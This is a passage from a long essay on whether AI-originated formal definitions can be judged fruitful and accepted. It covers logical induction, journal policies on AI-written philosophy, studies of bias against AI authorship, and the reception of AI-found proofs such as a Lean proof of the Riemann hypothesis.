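Standard probability theory, like the standard model of knowledge, assumes logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner has to be certain of it without calculating. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a framework for reasoners who need time to work out such consequences. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

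"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. The prices change daily as a slow process proves more theorems. The criterion for good reasoning is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount.

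Suppose a share that pays $1 if a sentence is true costs 30 cents, and a share in its negation costs 50 cents. A trader who buys both pays 80 cents and is certain to get $1 eventually, even without knowing what the sentence is about. If the market kept offering such bargains, the trader could exploit it. Now suppose the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stays at 5 cents as n increases. About a tenth of these sentences are true, so a trader who keeps buying them makes an average profit of 5 cents on each. As long as there is no efficient way to predict distant digits, the price has to approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) generalizes this argument to any pattern that a trader can find efficiently. The trader can profit if prices fail to reflect the pattern, so prices must come to reflect it.

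The framework also handles a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and worth $1, and otherwise it is worthless. Traders who bought below 50 cents and sold at or above it would leave the market with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to adjust their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

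In 2016 the early signs were good. Since at least 1950, philosophers and statisticians had suggested conditions that a good reasoner with limited time should meet, such as being well calibrated and avoiding certainty without proof. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many of these conditions follow from their single criterion, and that a computer program can satisfy it. This is close to what Tappenden looks for, because it explains why the conditions belong together. Violating any of them gives some trader a chance to profit. On Zahar's rule, a condition counts as a success only if the researchers did not design the criterion to produce it, and a finished paper rarely shows whether they did.

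Garrabrant and colleagues expected that economists and game theorists could already use their reasoners in place of perfect ones. They also hoped the theory would help AI developers give guarantees about systems that reason about themselves. But they called their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and nobody can compute how long its probabilities will take to become good. It also has no way to direct its computation toward particular questions, so users can't focus it on a conjecture that interests them.

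Later work has extended the theory from beliefs to decisions. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of agents that keep testing efficiently computable hypotheses about how to earn rewards, and follow the ones whose predicted rewards arrive. This is real progress, though not entirely independent of the original work, since Demski worked at the same institute as Garrabrant. Meeting the larger hopes for the theory would require an economist to reach a new conclusion by replacing perfect reasoners with logical inductors, or an engineer to derive a guarantee for a working system. The theorems of 2016 were a good reason to expect more theorems, but not to expect either of these results.

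### Ways to shorten the wait

Large numbers of AI agents could do years of research with a framework in a few weeks. But agents told to use a new definition of agency would use it whether or not it was fruitful, so their papers would not show that it was. A better design would randomly assign agents to use the new definition, an older one or none, and give them all the same problems and computing time. Given what Ke and colleagues found about other fields, some of the problems should come from subjects that the framework's author never considered.

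However, the agents may share the proposer's biases. Models make correlated errors, so a definition that seems natural to one will probably seem natural to others, and they may all overlook the same fault. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias if AI systems also write the problems and grade the answers. People would have to choose problems whose solutions anyone can check without accepting the definition, such as predicting how a trained system will behave in a new environment. That would limit the method to frameworks with checkable applications. Agents might also be able to use definitions that are too complicated for people, and their success would then be a poor predictor of whether people will adopt the framework.

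Backtests would use history instead. Researchers would train a model only on text from before, say, 1965, then ask it to rank several frameworks from the following years by how fruitful they would be. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt suggested a "science of philosophy" that would test models on new questions "with ground truth held back". Wen and colleagues ran a small backtest, splitting their data by date and hiding later papers from the search tool.

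A test of early judgment compiled from textbooks would include many successful frameworks but only the most famous failures, so a model could do well by learning what famous failures have in common. A better test would include every paper that introduced a formal definition in certain journals in certain years, regardless of its later success.

A framework's reception is an imperfect measure of its merit. Friedell's definition of common knowledge is equivalent to Aumann's, but hardly anyone noticed it. A test based on reception would reward a model for ranking Friedell's paper near the bottom, even though the paper contains a good definition. The test should therefore score definitions rather than papers, and count equivalent definitions as one.

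Sample size is another obstacle. If a model picks the more fruitful of two frameworks 64% of the time, researchers would need roughly 80 to 100 pairs to distinguish it reliably from guessing. It may be hard to find that many pairs where historians agree on which framework was more fruitful.

In Carl Shulman's plan, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several highly capable AI systems to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would test the systems on questions that people can check now, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then trust the one that did best on questions that nobody can check.

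Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about others. This is a serious problem for formal frameworks, because a system can succeed in pure mathematics while ignoring how people ordinarily use words. Selecting a system for that success would favor replacing the ordinary concept with a different one. If developers then asked the system to define deception, it might choose a definition that led to beautiful theorems but classified honest mistakes as deception.

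The plan is more promising for judging fruitfulness alone, because forecasts can be checked against later use. Mathematicians and AI systems now introduce new definitions so quickly that developers could ask each AI system to predict which of this month's definitions other people will use in proofs within a year, then check the predictions a year later. The AI system that predicts best could then help choose which definitions of agency or deception to study first, while people separately judge whether those definitions are faithful.

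## How philosophers and journals receive AI-written work

People can't judge whether an AI system's definition of deception is faithful until they have read it, and philosophers rely heavily on journals to decide what to read. In 2026, journals had to decide how to handle AI-written work. One published an article that an AI system had mostly written, then banned AI-authored content later that month.

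### An experiment at *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that was mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" who writes with a PhD student.

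Goldstein is the only listed author, and the article's acknowledgments mention Claude. A student who had written most of a paper could expect to be a co-author, but some journals refuse to list an AI system as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. A reader who looks only at the byline will therefore get the wrong idea of who wrote the article. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes the journal's editor as granting that it was "a reasonable question" whether journals should require more prominent disclosure.

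Goldstein's stated goal was to discover "new, important truths", and he thinks people will discover more of them by using AI well. The journal's editor in chief, Jason Brennan, also described the publication as an experiment. After the public discussion, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that Seth Lazar, an associate editor, supported the ban because journals identify talented researchers and give them credentials, as well as spreading new knowledge. He reasoned that people have many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to earn credentials.

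This reason would exclude an AI-written paper whatever its quality, even if its framework were as good as Aumann's. A critic could reply that publication is a valuable credential only because journals publish the best work, so a journal that rejected much of that work would gradually lose its authority. Lazar could answer that a chess title is still a meaningful credential even though computers play better than any human.

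The episode is weak evidence about whether AI systems can originate philosophical ideas, because the thesis was Goldstein's. It shows that a good journal was willing to publish prose by an AI system, at least once.

### What the rules allow

The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS) adopted a detailed policy in October. The policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026), describes philosophy as "conducted by persons, for persons", and as aiming at understanding, not just at producing truths. Lazar takes a similar view in his other role as executive editor of a new annual series, *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (OSPAIC). Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes him on the idea that philosophical progress is more than an accumulation of true claims. An AI-made framework could still provide understanding, though it would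 not be philosophy by persons. For example, the explanation of why the two generals can't coordinate would be just as illuminating if a machine had found it.

BJPS strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate "arguments, proofs, examples, and so forth". The more an author does so, the more likely the editors are to reject the paper without sending it to referees. The policy doesn't mention definitions, but it does mention a paper's "overall conceptualization", which surely includes its central definition. A person who wrote every sentence of a paper would therefore still risk rejection if an AI system had found that definition.

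The editors may allow authors to use AI in technical work such as writing code for formal models. It is unclear whether this covers a Lean proof, which is both a proof and code. Read literally, the policy would also discourage a paper based on LEO-II's discovery that Gödel's axioms contradict each other, though the editors were probably thinking of language models.

The journal *Ethics* puts more weight on honesty about sources. Under its policy, reported in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, authors commit plagiarism if they present an AI tool's sentences or list of objections as their own. They must also disclose which tools they used and how. Human authors could apparently submit a paper built on an AI system's definition if they disclosed it. The main rule in OSPAIC's *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* bars papers "written by AI" and refers authors to a separate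 policy on AI use.

Rules about using AI for ideas are harder to enforce than rules about using it for prose. BJPS requires authors to declare all use of AI, including the tools, dates, and the exact prompts if the use was complicated, and it may retract papers whose authors conceal it. But if someone works out a definition with a chatbot and writes it up alone, the text contains no trace of the chatbot. Honest authors may be at a disadvantage, because the declaration gives editors a reason to reject the paper. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) argues that disclosing heavy AI use damages an author's reputation, and proposes a separate venue for such work.

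Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, suggests a simpler rule, discussed in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg 2026). Other things equal, authors may ask an AI system to do whatever they could acceptably ask a person to do. They may ask it for objections to a thesis, but not have it write the article and then take the credit. The rule also gives a sensible answer for frameworks. A colleague who thought of a paper's central definition would deserve prominent credit, so authors should be equally open about a definition that came from an AI system.

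### Authorship as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argued in July 2026 that journals should reject AI-written submissions. Daily Nous quotes his argument at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but says that nobody has time to evaluate every argument, so readers need evidence about which texts deserve their attention. A journal's approval and an expert's authorship both provide such evidence.

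He thinks human experts currently reason better than language models, and that the experts' choice of words reflects distinctions they may not notice they are making. An expert who only approves a model's draft doesn't supply the same evidence, because an approximate word is easy to accept once it is on the page, and "nodding along" takes less thought than writing.

The argument is especially strong for definitions, because one clause can matter a great deal. Sakama and colleagues' two definitions of lying differ only in their last clause, and someone skimming a machine's draft could easily approve the first without thinking of the case of the crime boss and the undercover agent.

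In the comments, the philosopher Dale Miller replied that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that the author's identity hardly matters. An anonymous logician answered that even papers in top journals vary greatly in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Miller conceded that a respected name helps, but doubted that a paper by an unknown human deserved more attention than one by an AI system. Miller's argument from publication doesn't help referees, who have to judge a paper before the journal has accepted it.

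Another commenter, Matthew Braham, asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would stop being worth reading if an AI system had found it. It would be worth reading whoever found it, but a proof assistant can check a proof, so readers don't need to rely on its author's reputation. Nothing comparable can check whether a definition of agency captures agency, and readers may have to study the definition for weeks before they can tell. One commenter had noticed this problem on a smaller scale. They had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort, but they couldn't assume this about a difficult passage by Claude.

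Schwitzgebel's argument depends on how good AI systems are. If several machine-made definitions turned out to be fruitful, people would have reason to read a new one because a particular system had written it. The argument supports rejecting AI-written papers now, but it wouldn't if AI systems became better than experts. Lazar's point about credentials and BJPS's view that philosophy is done by persons would still apply.

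### The case for a human sponsor

Philosophers on the other side have argued since 2024 that journals exist mainly to spread significant contributions, so a journal that refuses an excellent paper because an AI system wrote it deprives philosophers of something useful. They propose that journals require a human sponsor for each AI-written manuscript. The sponsor would be accountable for the paper, and the requirement would keep the number of submissions manageable. Some journals or volumes could remain open only to humans, just as some journals publish only undergraduates.

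These philosophers reject the objections that their proposal would ruin the job market, discourage people from doing philosophy and violate justified norms of publishing. Whether they are right about the job market depends partly on how universities would count sponsored papers. If a sponsored paper counted as much as one the sponsor had written, people could collect credentials with little effort, which worries Lazar.

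Sponsorship also answers part of Schwitzgebel's argument, because a respected philosopher who puts their name to a paper gives readers a reason to look at it. He could reply that this is only the passive approval he distrusts, but the sponsor of a formal framework could also apply the definition to cases that other people had chosen in advance, check that the Lean statements match the English ones, and publish the failures with the paper. Readers could then judge the sponsor's work as well as the AI's.

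Requiring a sponsor would not limit submissions much if one person could sponsor hundreds of papers. Weinberg notes that AI-generated submissions have already flooded some journals. Patrick Lin, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument, warned that people using AI can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them, and said ignoring AI-assisted writing is a reasonable way to cope. Frameworks would make this problem worse because each takes so long to evaluate. OSPAIC allows one submission per person, and a similar limit on sponsors would make each sponsor choose the framework they thought best.

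### How much AI text philosophers already publish

Eli Alshanetsky, who also commented on Schwitzgebel's argument, agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence. But Alshanetsky objected that nobody can publicly verify who wrote a paper, so journals would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Noichl, who had used language models to map the philosophy of AI, has since tried to measure how common AI-written text is.

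*How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (Daily Nous, 2026) estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The estimate comes from running an open-source detector called MELD on a sample of 11,957 published philosophy papers, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. If the detector still flags 1% of human-written papers by mistake, false alarms explain only about one of the 12 percentage points. The article notes, however, that a different detector or threshold would give a different figure.

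The estimate counts any text that has passed through a language model, including a translation or a light edit, so it does not mean that AI systems wrote 12% of the papers. In a similar study of law reviews, another detector, Pangram, flagged 25 of 165 articles from 2026, or 15.2% (Leiter Reports, 2026). But only 1.1% of all the words appeared to come from AI, and only one article seemed to be mostly AI-written.

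Neither figure measures how many papers contain ideas from AI. A detector would miss an AI system's definition of deception if a philosopher had explained it in their own words. It might also flag a philosopher's own definition if a chatbot had translated the paper from German.

Detection of AI-written work is likely to improve. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) describes a preprint in which frontier models, given a single text, could often tell whether a human or an AI system had written it, and sometimes which human. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 56% of private peer reviews. This ability could help journals enforce their rules, but it also threatens anonymous refereeing.

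To protect confidentiality, BJPS forbids referees and editors to share manuscripts with any AI tool, and names Pangram specifically. The journal has therefore given up one of the best ways to enforce its own limits on AI prose. Noichl's method suggests a compromise, since a journal could run an open detector on its own computers without sending manuscripts to anyone.

### Whether the author's identity changes the verdict

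Referees may judge a paper differently if they learn that an AI system helped to write it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with literary style. In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau told the same story in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which of two passages better matched a given style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped.

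| Labels | People chose GPT-4's passage | AI models chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. These effects are 0.28 and 0.70 on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. The effect on people may partly reflect Queneau's fame, because the human-author label named him. Haverals and Martin found similar effects with plain labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but tested these only on AI models. Anyone who uses AI judges to choose among frameworks should therefore hide the authors' identities from them.

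In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios, including moral dilemmas, from 30 people and two models in the GPT-3.5 family. Another 230 people read answers without labels, guessed whether each came from a human or an AI system, and said whether they agreed with it. In the two main versions of the test, 64% and 71% of the guesses were right. Qian works at Google DeepMind.

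In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, people agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, by 0.31 to 0.67 standard deviations, which is a small to fairly large effect.

Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but people may instead have guessed that an answer came from AI because they disagreed with it. The Princeton experiment avoids this problem because its researchers assigned the labels at random.

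Both experiments used old models and mostly tested people without special training. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports a three-year study of 16 philosophers and philosophy students. The participants wrote questions that they thought would best distinguish humans from AI. Eleven philosophers with doctorates each answered one question, and a current GPT model answered them all. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. In 2023 the model averaged 2.85 and the philosophers 3.45. In 2025 the model averaged 4.35 and the philosophers 3.91.

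In interviews over the same period, the participants first resisted AI, then treated it as a useful tool, and then denied in principle that it could philosophize. They credited it with skill in formal logic but increasingly identified real philosophy with lived experience, commitment to values and the willingness to question one's own assumptions. One participant said in 2025 that AI always works within a given framework and "doesn't question the framework itself". The test could neither confirm nor refute this, because it required answers to set questions rather than new frameworks.

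Weinberg suspects that the participants partly moved the goalposts as AI improved and partly learned from the experience what they valued in philosophy. A reader can also consistently find a text original and deny that its author understands anything. But if philosophers keep drawing the boundary of philosophy this way, they might accept an AI system's definition of agency as useful mathematics and still not count it as philosophy.

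The study included too few people to show how common this combination of attitudes is, though it does show that the combination exists. The model's lead was smallest on originality, 3.8 to 3.6, and a gap that size could easily be chance. The raters were fluent Chinese speakers recruited through social media, and philosophers elsewhere may think differently.

None of these studies used a formal framework. Labels probably matter less for the parts that Lean can check, since a referee who distrusts AI still has to accept a verified proof. They may matter more when referees judge whether a definition captures the concept, because there is no agreed test for this, just as there is none for literary style. Referees also spend much longer on a paper than the participants spent on a passage, and the extra time could weaken the effect of a label or help referees find reasons for a prejudice.

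Journals could directly measure how knowing about AI use affects reviewers' verdicts, which the AI Philosophy Competition can't do because its judges know that every entry is mostly AI-written. BJPS already gives referees each author's statement about AI use. It could withhold the statement from a random half of referees until they submit their reports, then compare the two groups' verdicts. But it would first have to send more papers with AI-generated arguments and proofs to referees, because under its current policy editors are most likely to reject those papers before review.

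## Whether past patterns of acceptance carry over to machine proposals

A journal can publish an AI system's definition without anyone accepting it. Formal concepts have usually gained acceptance through some mix of convergence, a persuasive analysis of the informal notion, theorems, tools that other people adopt, and advocates who teach and defend the concept. The history of computability shows that the same person can find some of these much more persuasive than others.

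### What persuaded Gödel

In the early 1930s mathematicians had no exact definition of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church proposed one based on his lambda calculus, a system for rewriting expressions, and Kurt Gödel told him it was "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In 1934 Gödel gave a definition based on systems of equations, but he wasn't convinced that it covered every calculation either. Church and his student Stephen Kleene then proved that the two definitions were equivalent. Gödel still had doubts, which were reasonable because two equivalent definitions can leave out the same calculations.

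Kleene needed less convincing. He tried to construct a calculable function that Church's definition did not cover, saw why the standard construction fails, and became a supporter overnight.

Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of a person calculating with pencil and paper changed Gödel's mind. Turing argued that the person can use only finitely many symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a few symbols at a glance, which is why nobody can see immediately whether two long rows of 9s have the same length. The person also has only finitely many relevant states of mind, and the current state and the symbols in view determine the next step. A simple machine can copy each step, so it can do any calculation the person can. Gödel later wrote that Turing's work made possible a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a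 formal system.

Advocates mattered too. Church had published his own definition of computability before Turing, but his 1937 review of Turing's paper said that Turing's definition made the match with the ordinary notion immediately evident. Halpern and Moses championed common knowledge as a formal concept and wrote a textbook on reasoning about knowledge with two colleagues. Friedell's definition of common knowledge, which was neglected, had no such advocates.

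### Which of these need a human originator

A theorem or a tool can be accepted without a human author. An AI system could publish a test along with its definition, as MASK did for lying. AI systems could also converge on the same framework without humans, but they would have to reach it independently, and current models are mostly not independent of one another.

It is less clear whether a persuasive analysis would be accepted from a machine. Turing's readers didn't have to trust him, because they had all done arithmetic on paper and could check each assumption against their own experience. His argument would have been just as good from a machine. But calculation is unusually easy to analyze this way, since people do it in explicit steps. People don't follow written rules when they deceive someone, so an AI system's analysis of deception would have to appeal to judgments about cases, and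 people disagree about those.

Advocacy seems to depend most on people, but the advocate doesn't have to be the originator. Lewis died in 2001, and two years later Cubitt and Sugden published the repair his account of common knowledge needed. An AI system can also explain its own work, as Astra did when Moshkovitz asked it about the Unique Games proof. But it can't easily build a reputation for answering objections well, because developers replace models every few months and a later model may defend the same definition differently.

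### The four-color theorem

Mathematicians have had half a century to get used to proofs that no person can read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. They supposed that some map needed five and considered the smallest such map, which they showed must contain at least one of almost 1,500 arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest counterexample, because a four-coloring of a smaller map could always be turned into a four-coloring of the whole, and so no map needs five colors.

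In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem wasn't a proof in the traditional sense, because no mathematician could survey it. He imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves so many important theorems that other Martians begin to accept results just because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people had better evidence that computers were reliable. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that it is one, not part of what makes it one.

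Four mathematicians published a simpler proof of the four color theorem in 1997, with 633 arrangements, but it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq. This removed nearly all the remaining doubt about correctness without making the proof any easier to survey.

The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true, and that people wanted to understand why it was. Collas (2026) quotes a line from the same essay in a discussion of AI: "What we are producing is human understanding". If Thurston was right, the formal proof of 2005 confirmed something that few mathematicians still doubted.

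### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The four-color theorem was formally proved 29 years after its first proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was formal from the start. He had found it with Claude. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper.

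The code ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read, but it could be checked without being read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had already vetted the statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs that they can't accept a false one.

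On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version proves the same statements as the original and passed every check by the next day.

Mathematicians knew within a day that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but they are still working out why. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein also wrote a guide, which had reached 265 pages by November 22. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms. The Lean code proves everything needed, but the guide does not yet prove any of the thirteen statements outright.

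### Whether solving problems is the point

Two months earlier, Tao had posted a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and argued that AI companies' rush to solve famous ones was harming mathematics. A solution used to be a sign of new ideas, which people would discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories also wrote that ideas conceived by AI would "never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

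There is some evidence for that last claim, which is about reception and applies to definitions at least as well as to proofs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Math, Inc. used AI to formalize sphere-packing results that a team of mathematicians was already working on. The team found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and redid the work, with plenty of help from AI. Kevin Buzzard likewise continued his own formalization of a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof. But other mathematicians did build on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which Avigad and colleagues praise for contributing to understanding. All of these results came from AI, and their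 reception seems to have depended on whether people could use them.

Not all mathematicians share the Fields medallists' view. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those, like himself, who mainly want to solve problems and use understanding to do so. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), says that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, already ran to thousands of pages that no individual could fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's work, as it sometimes does with human work.

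The Fields medallists' view is harder to reject for a philosophical framework, though. Someone who only wants the Riemann hypothesis settled can be satisfied with a proof that nobody understands. But people couldn't apply a definition of agency they didn't understand, so it wouldn't settle anything.

### Who gets the credit

Mathematicians also disagree about who should be listed as the author of such work. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) notes that the unit distance paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had achieved the result, so nobody should single out the people who wrote the last prompts. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead lists Claude as an author. Most publishers don't accept an AI system as an author.

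The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends this as a political position rather than deriving it from an abstract concept of an author. Several mathematicians had said they didn't sign the declaration because they thought an AI system that finds a valid proof could sometimes deserve authorship.

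None of this has made anyone doubt the theorems, but credit could still affect whether a definition is accepted. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, lists answering questions and concerns about the work among the duties of an author. A definition leaves many more questions about whether it is right than a checked proof does, and a critic can't tell from a byline that reads "OpenAI" or "Claude" who will reply to a counterexample in three years' time.

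### No agreed statement

The Lean community could certify the proof in a day because the hard part, deciding exactly what to prove, had been settled for more than a century and a half. Experts had written the statement in Lean before Alpöge's proof existed, so the community only had to confirm that he had proved it. The same was true of the four-color theorem and the Unique Games Conjecture. A new definition of deception has no earlier statement to be compared with, because the definition is itself the proposal.

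Even a familiar statement can be harder to check than it looks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For one paper, on a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

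A system built by the company Axiom has proved the classification of the finite simple groups in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Some define the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to none of the infinite families. In mid-November the mathematician behind the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. By far the best evidence that they were right was that the system had proved the theorem.

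This is an example of people accepting machine-written definitions because of what the machine proved with them. The proof could support the definitions because mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true of the groups they had in mind. If a definition had described the wrong group, the list would probably have been missing a real one, and the theorem would have been false and impossible to prove. This method is better at catching definitions that leave groups out than definitions that include too many, since a definition loose enough to cover every group would make the theorem trivially true.

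The same thing could work for deception only if people already accepted a theorem about it that was hard enough that a wrong definition would probably make it false. They don't have one. One existing result is that a lie combined with a sincere statement is another lie, but this is far too easy, because many bad definitions would satisfy it.

### Reasons to expect the patterns to transfer

People have long judged definitions partly by their results, which don't depend on who found them. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) suggests that mathematicians prize solving open problems partly because it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. A machine's definition could likewise earn attention by solving a problem that people had stated without it. Harmonic entropy did this for the core in elections, and three people put their names to the result.

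People also adopt machine ideas when they see them work. After the chess program AlphaZero began winning games in 2017 by pushing the pawns at the edge of the board, Magnus Carlsen and other leading players pushed theirs more often. In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026), a mathematician compares OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, so the comparison suits theorems better than definitions.

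Unreadable exposition is probably the easiest obstacle to fix. Sernau and colleagues shortened the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to rewrite OpenAI's papers and supply missing citations. MathHelm (2026) gives mathematicians a place to discuss AI-generated papers. An advisory group on OpenAI's results, quoted by Weinberg, described the October release as the beginning of human understanding of the work. The group also asked OpenAI to publish the prompts and the model's reasoning. This would help even more with a definition, because readers could see which alternatives the system had rejected.

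### Reasons to doubt it

The volunteers came because the problems were famous. Huiberts (2026) writes in *This is normal bad work* that a mathematician's ideas don't enter the canon until the author has explained them properly, and that OpenAI had left this duty to others. Others will do it for the Unique Games Conjecture, but they are much less likely to do it for the 200th machine-made definition of agency. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians never asked for the work. Philosophers could make the same complaint, and they would have less reason to be grateful for the answers.

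The number of proposals is already growing fast in mathematics. The share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, about half disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine. Mathematicians can sort these papers by whether they solve known problems and whether Lean accepts their proofs. Philosophers could use neither test to choose among rival definitions of deception.

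A large amount of good work can drive researchers out of a field. Thurston described proving so many theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) in the 1970s that other mathematicians left the subject. He thought there were still questions to answer, and he partly blamed his papers, which recorded the results without conveying how he thought about them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and many people joined him. An AI system could have the same effect as his work on foliations, on a much larger scale.

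### What would favor each view

The rewriting of OpenAI's papers is a natural experiment in whether people can adopt a machine's concepts as well as its theorems, because whoever rewrites a proof has to choose which of the machine's definitions to keep. It would be good evidence that they can if most of the new constructions are kept, appear in other people's papers within a few years, and are used on problems the model never worked on. If the rewriters keep the theorems but replace the concepts with familiar ones, as the sphere-packing team replaced the AI-written code, the acceptance of machine proofs will have been a poor guide to the acceptance of machine frameworks.

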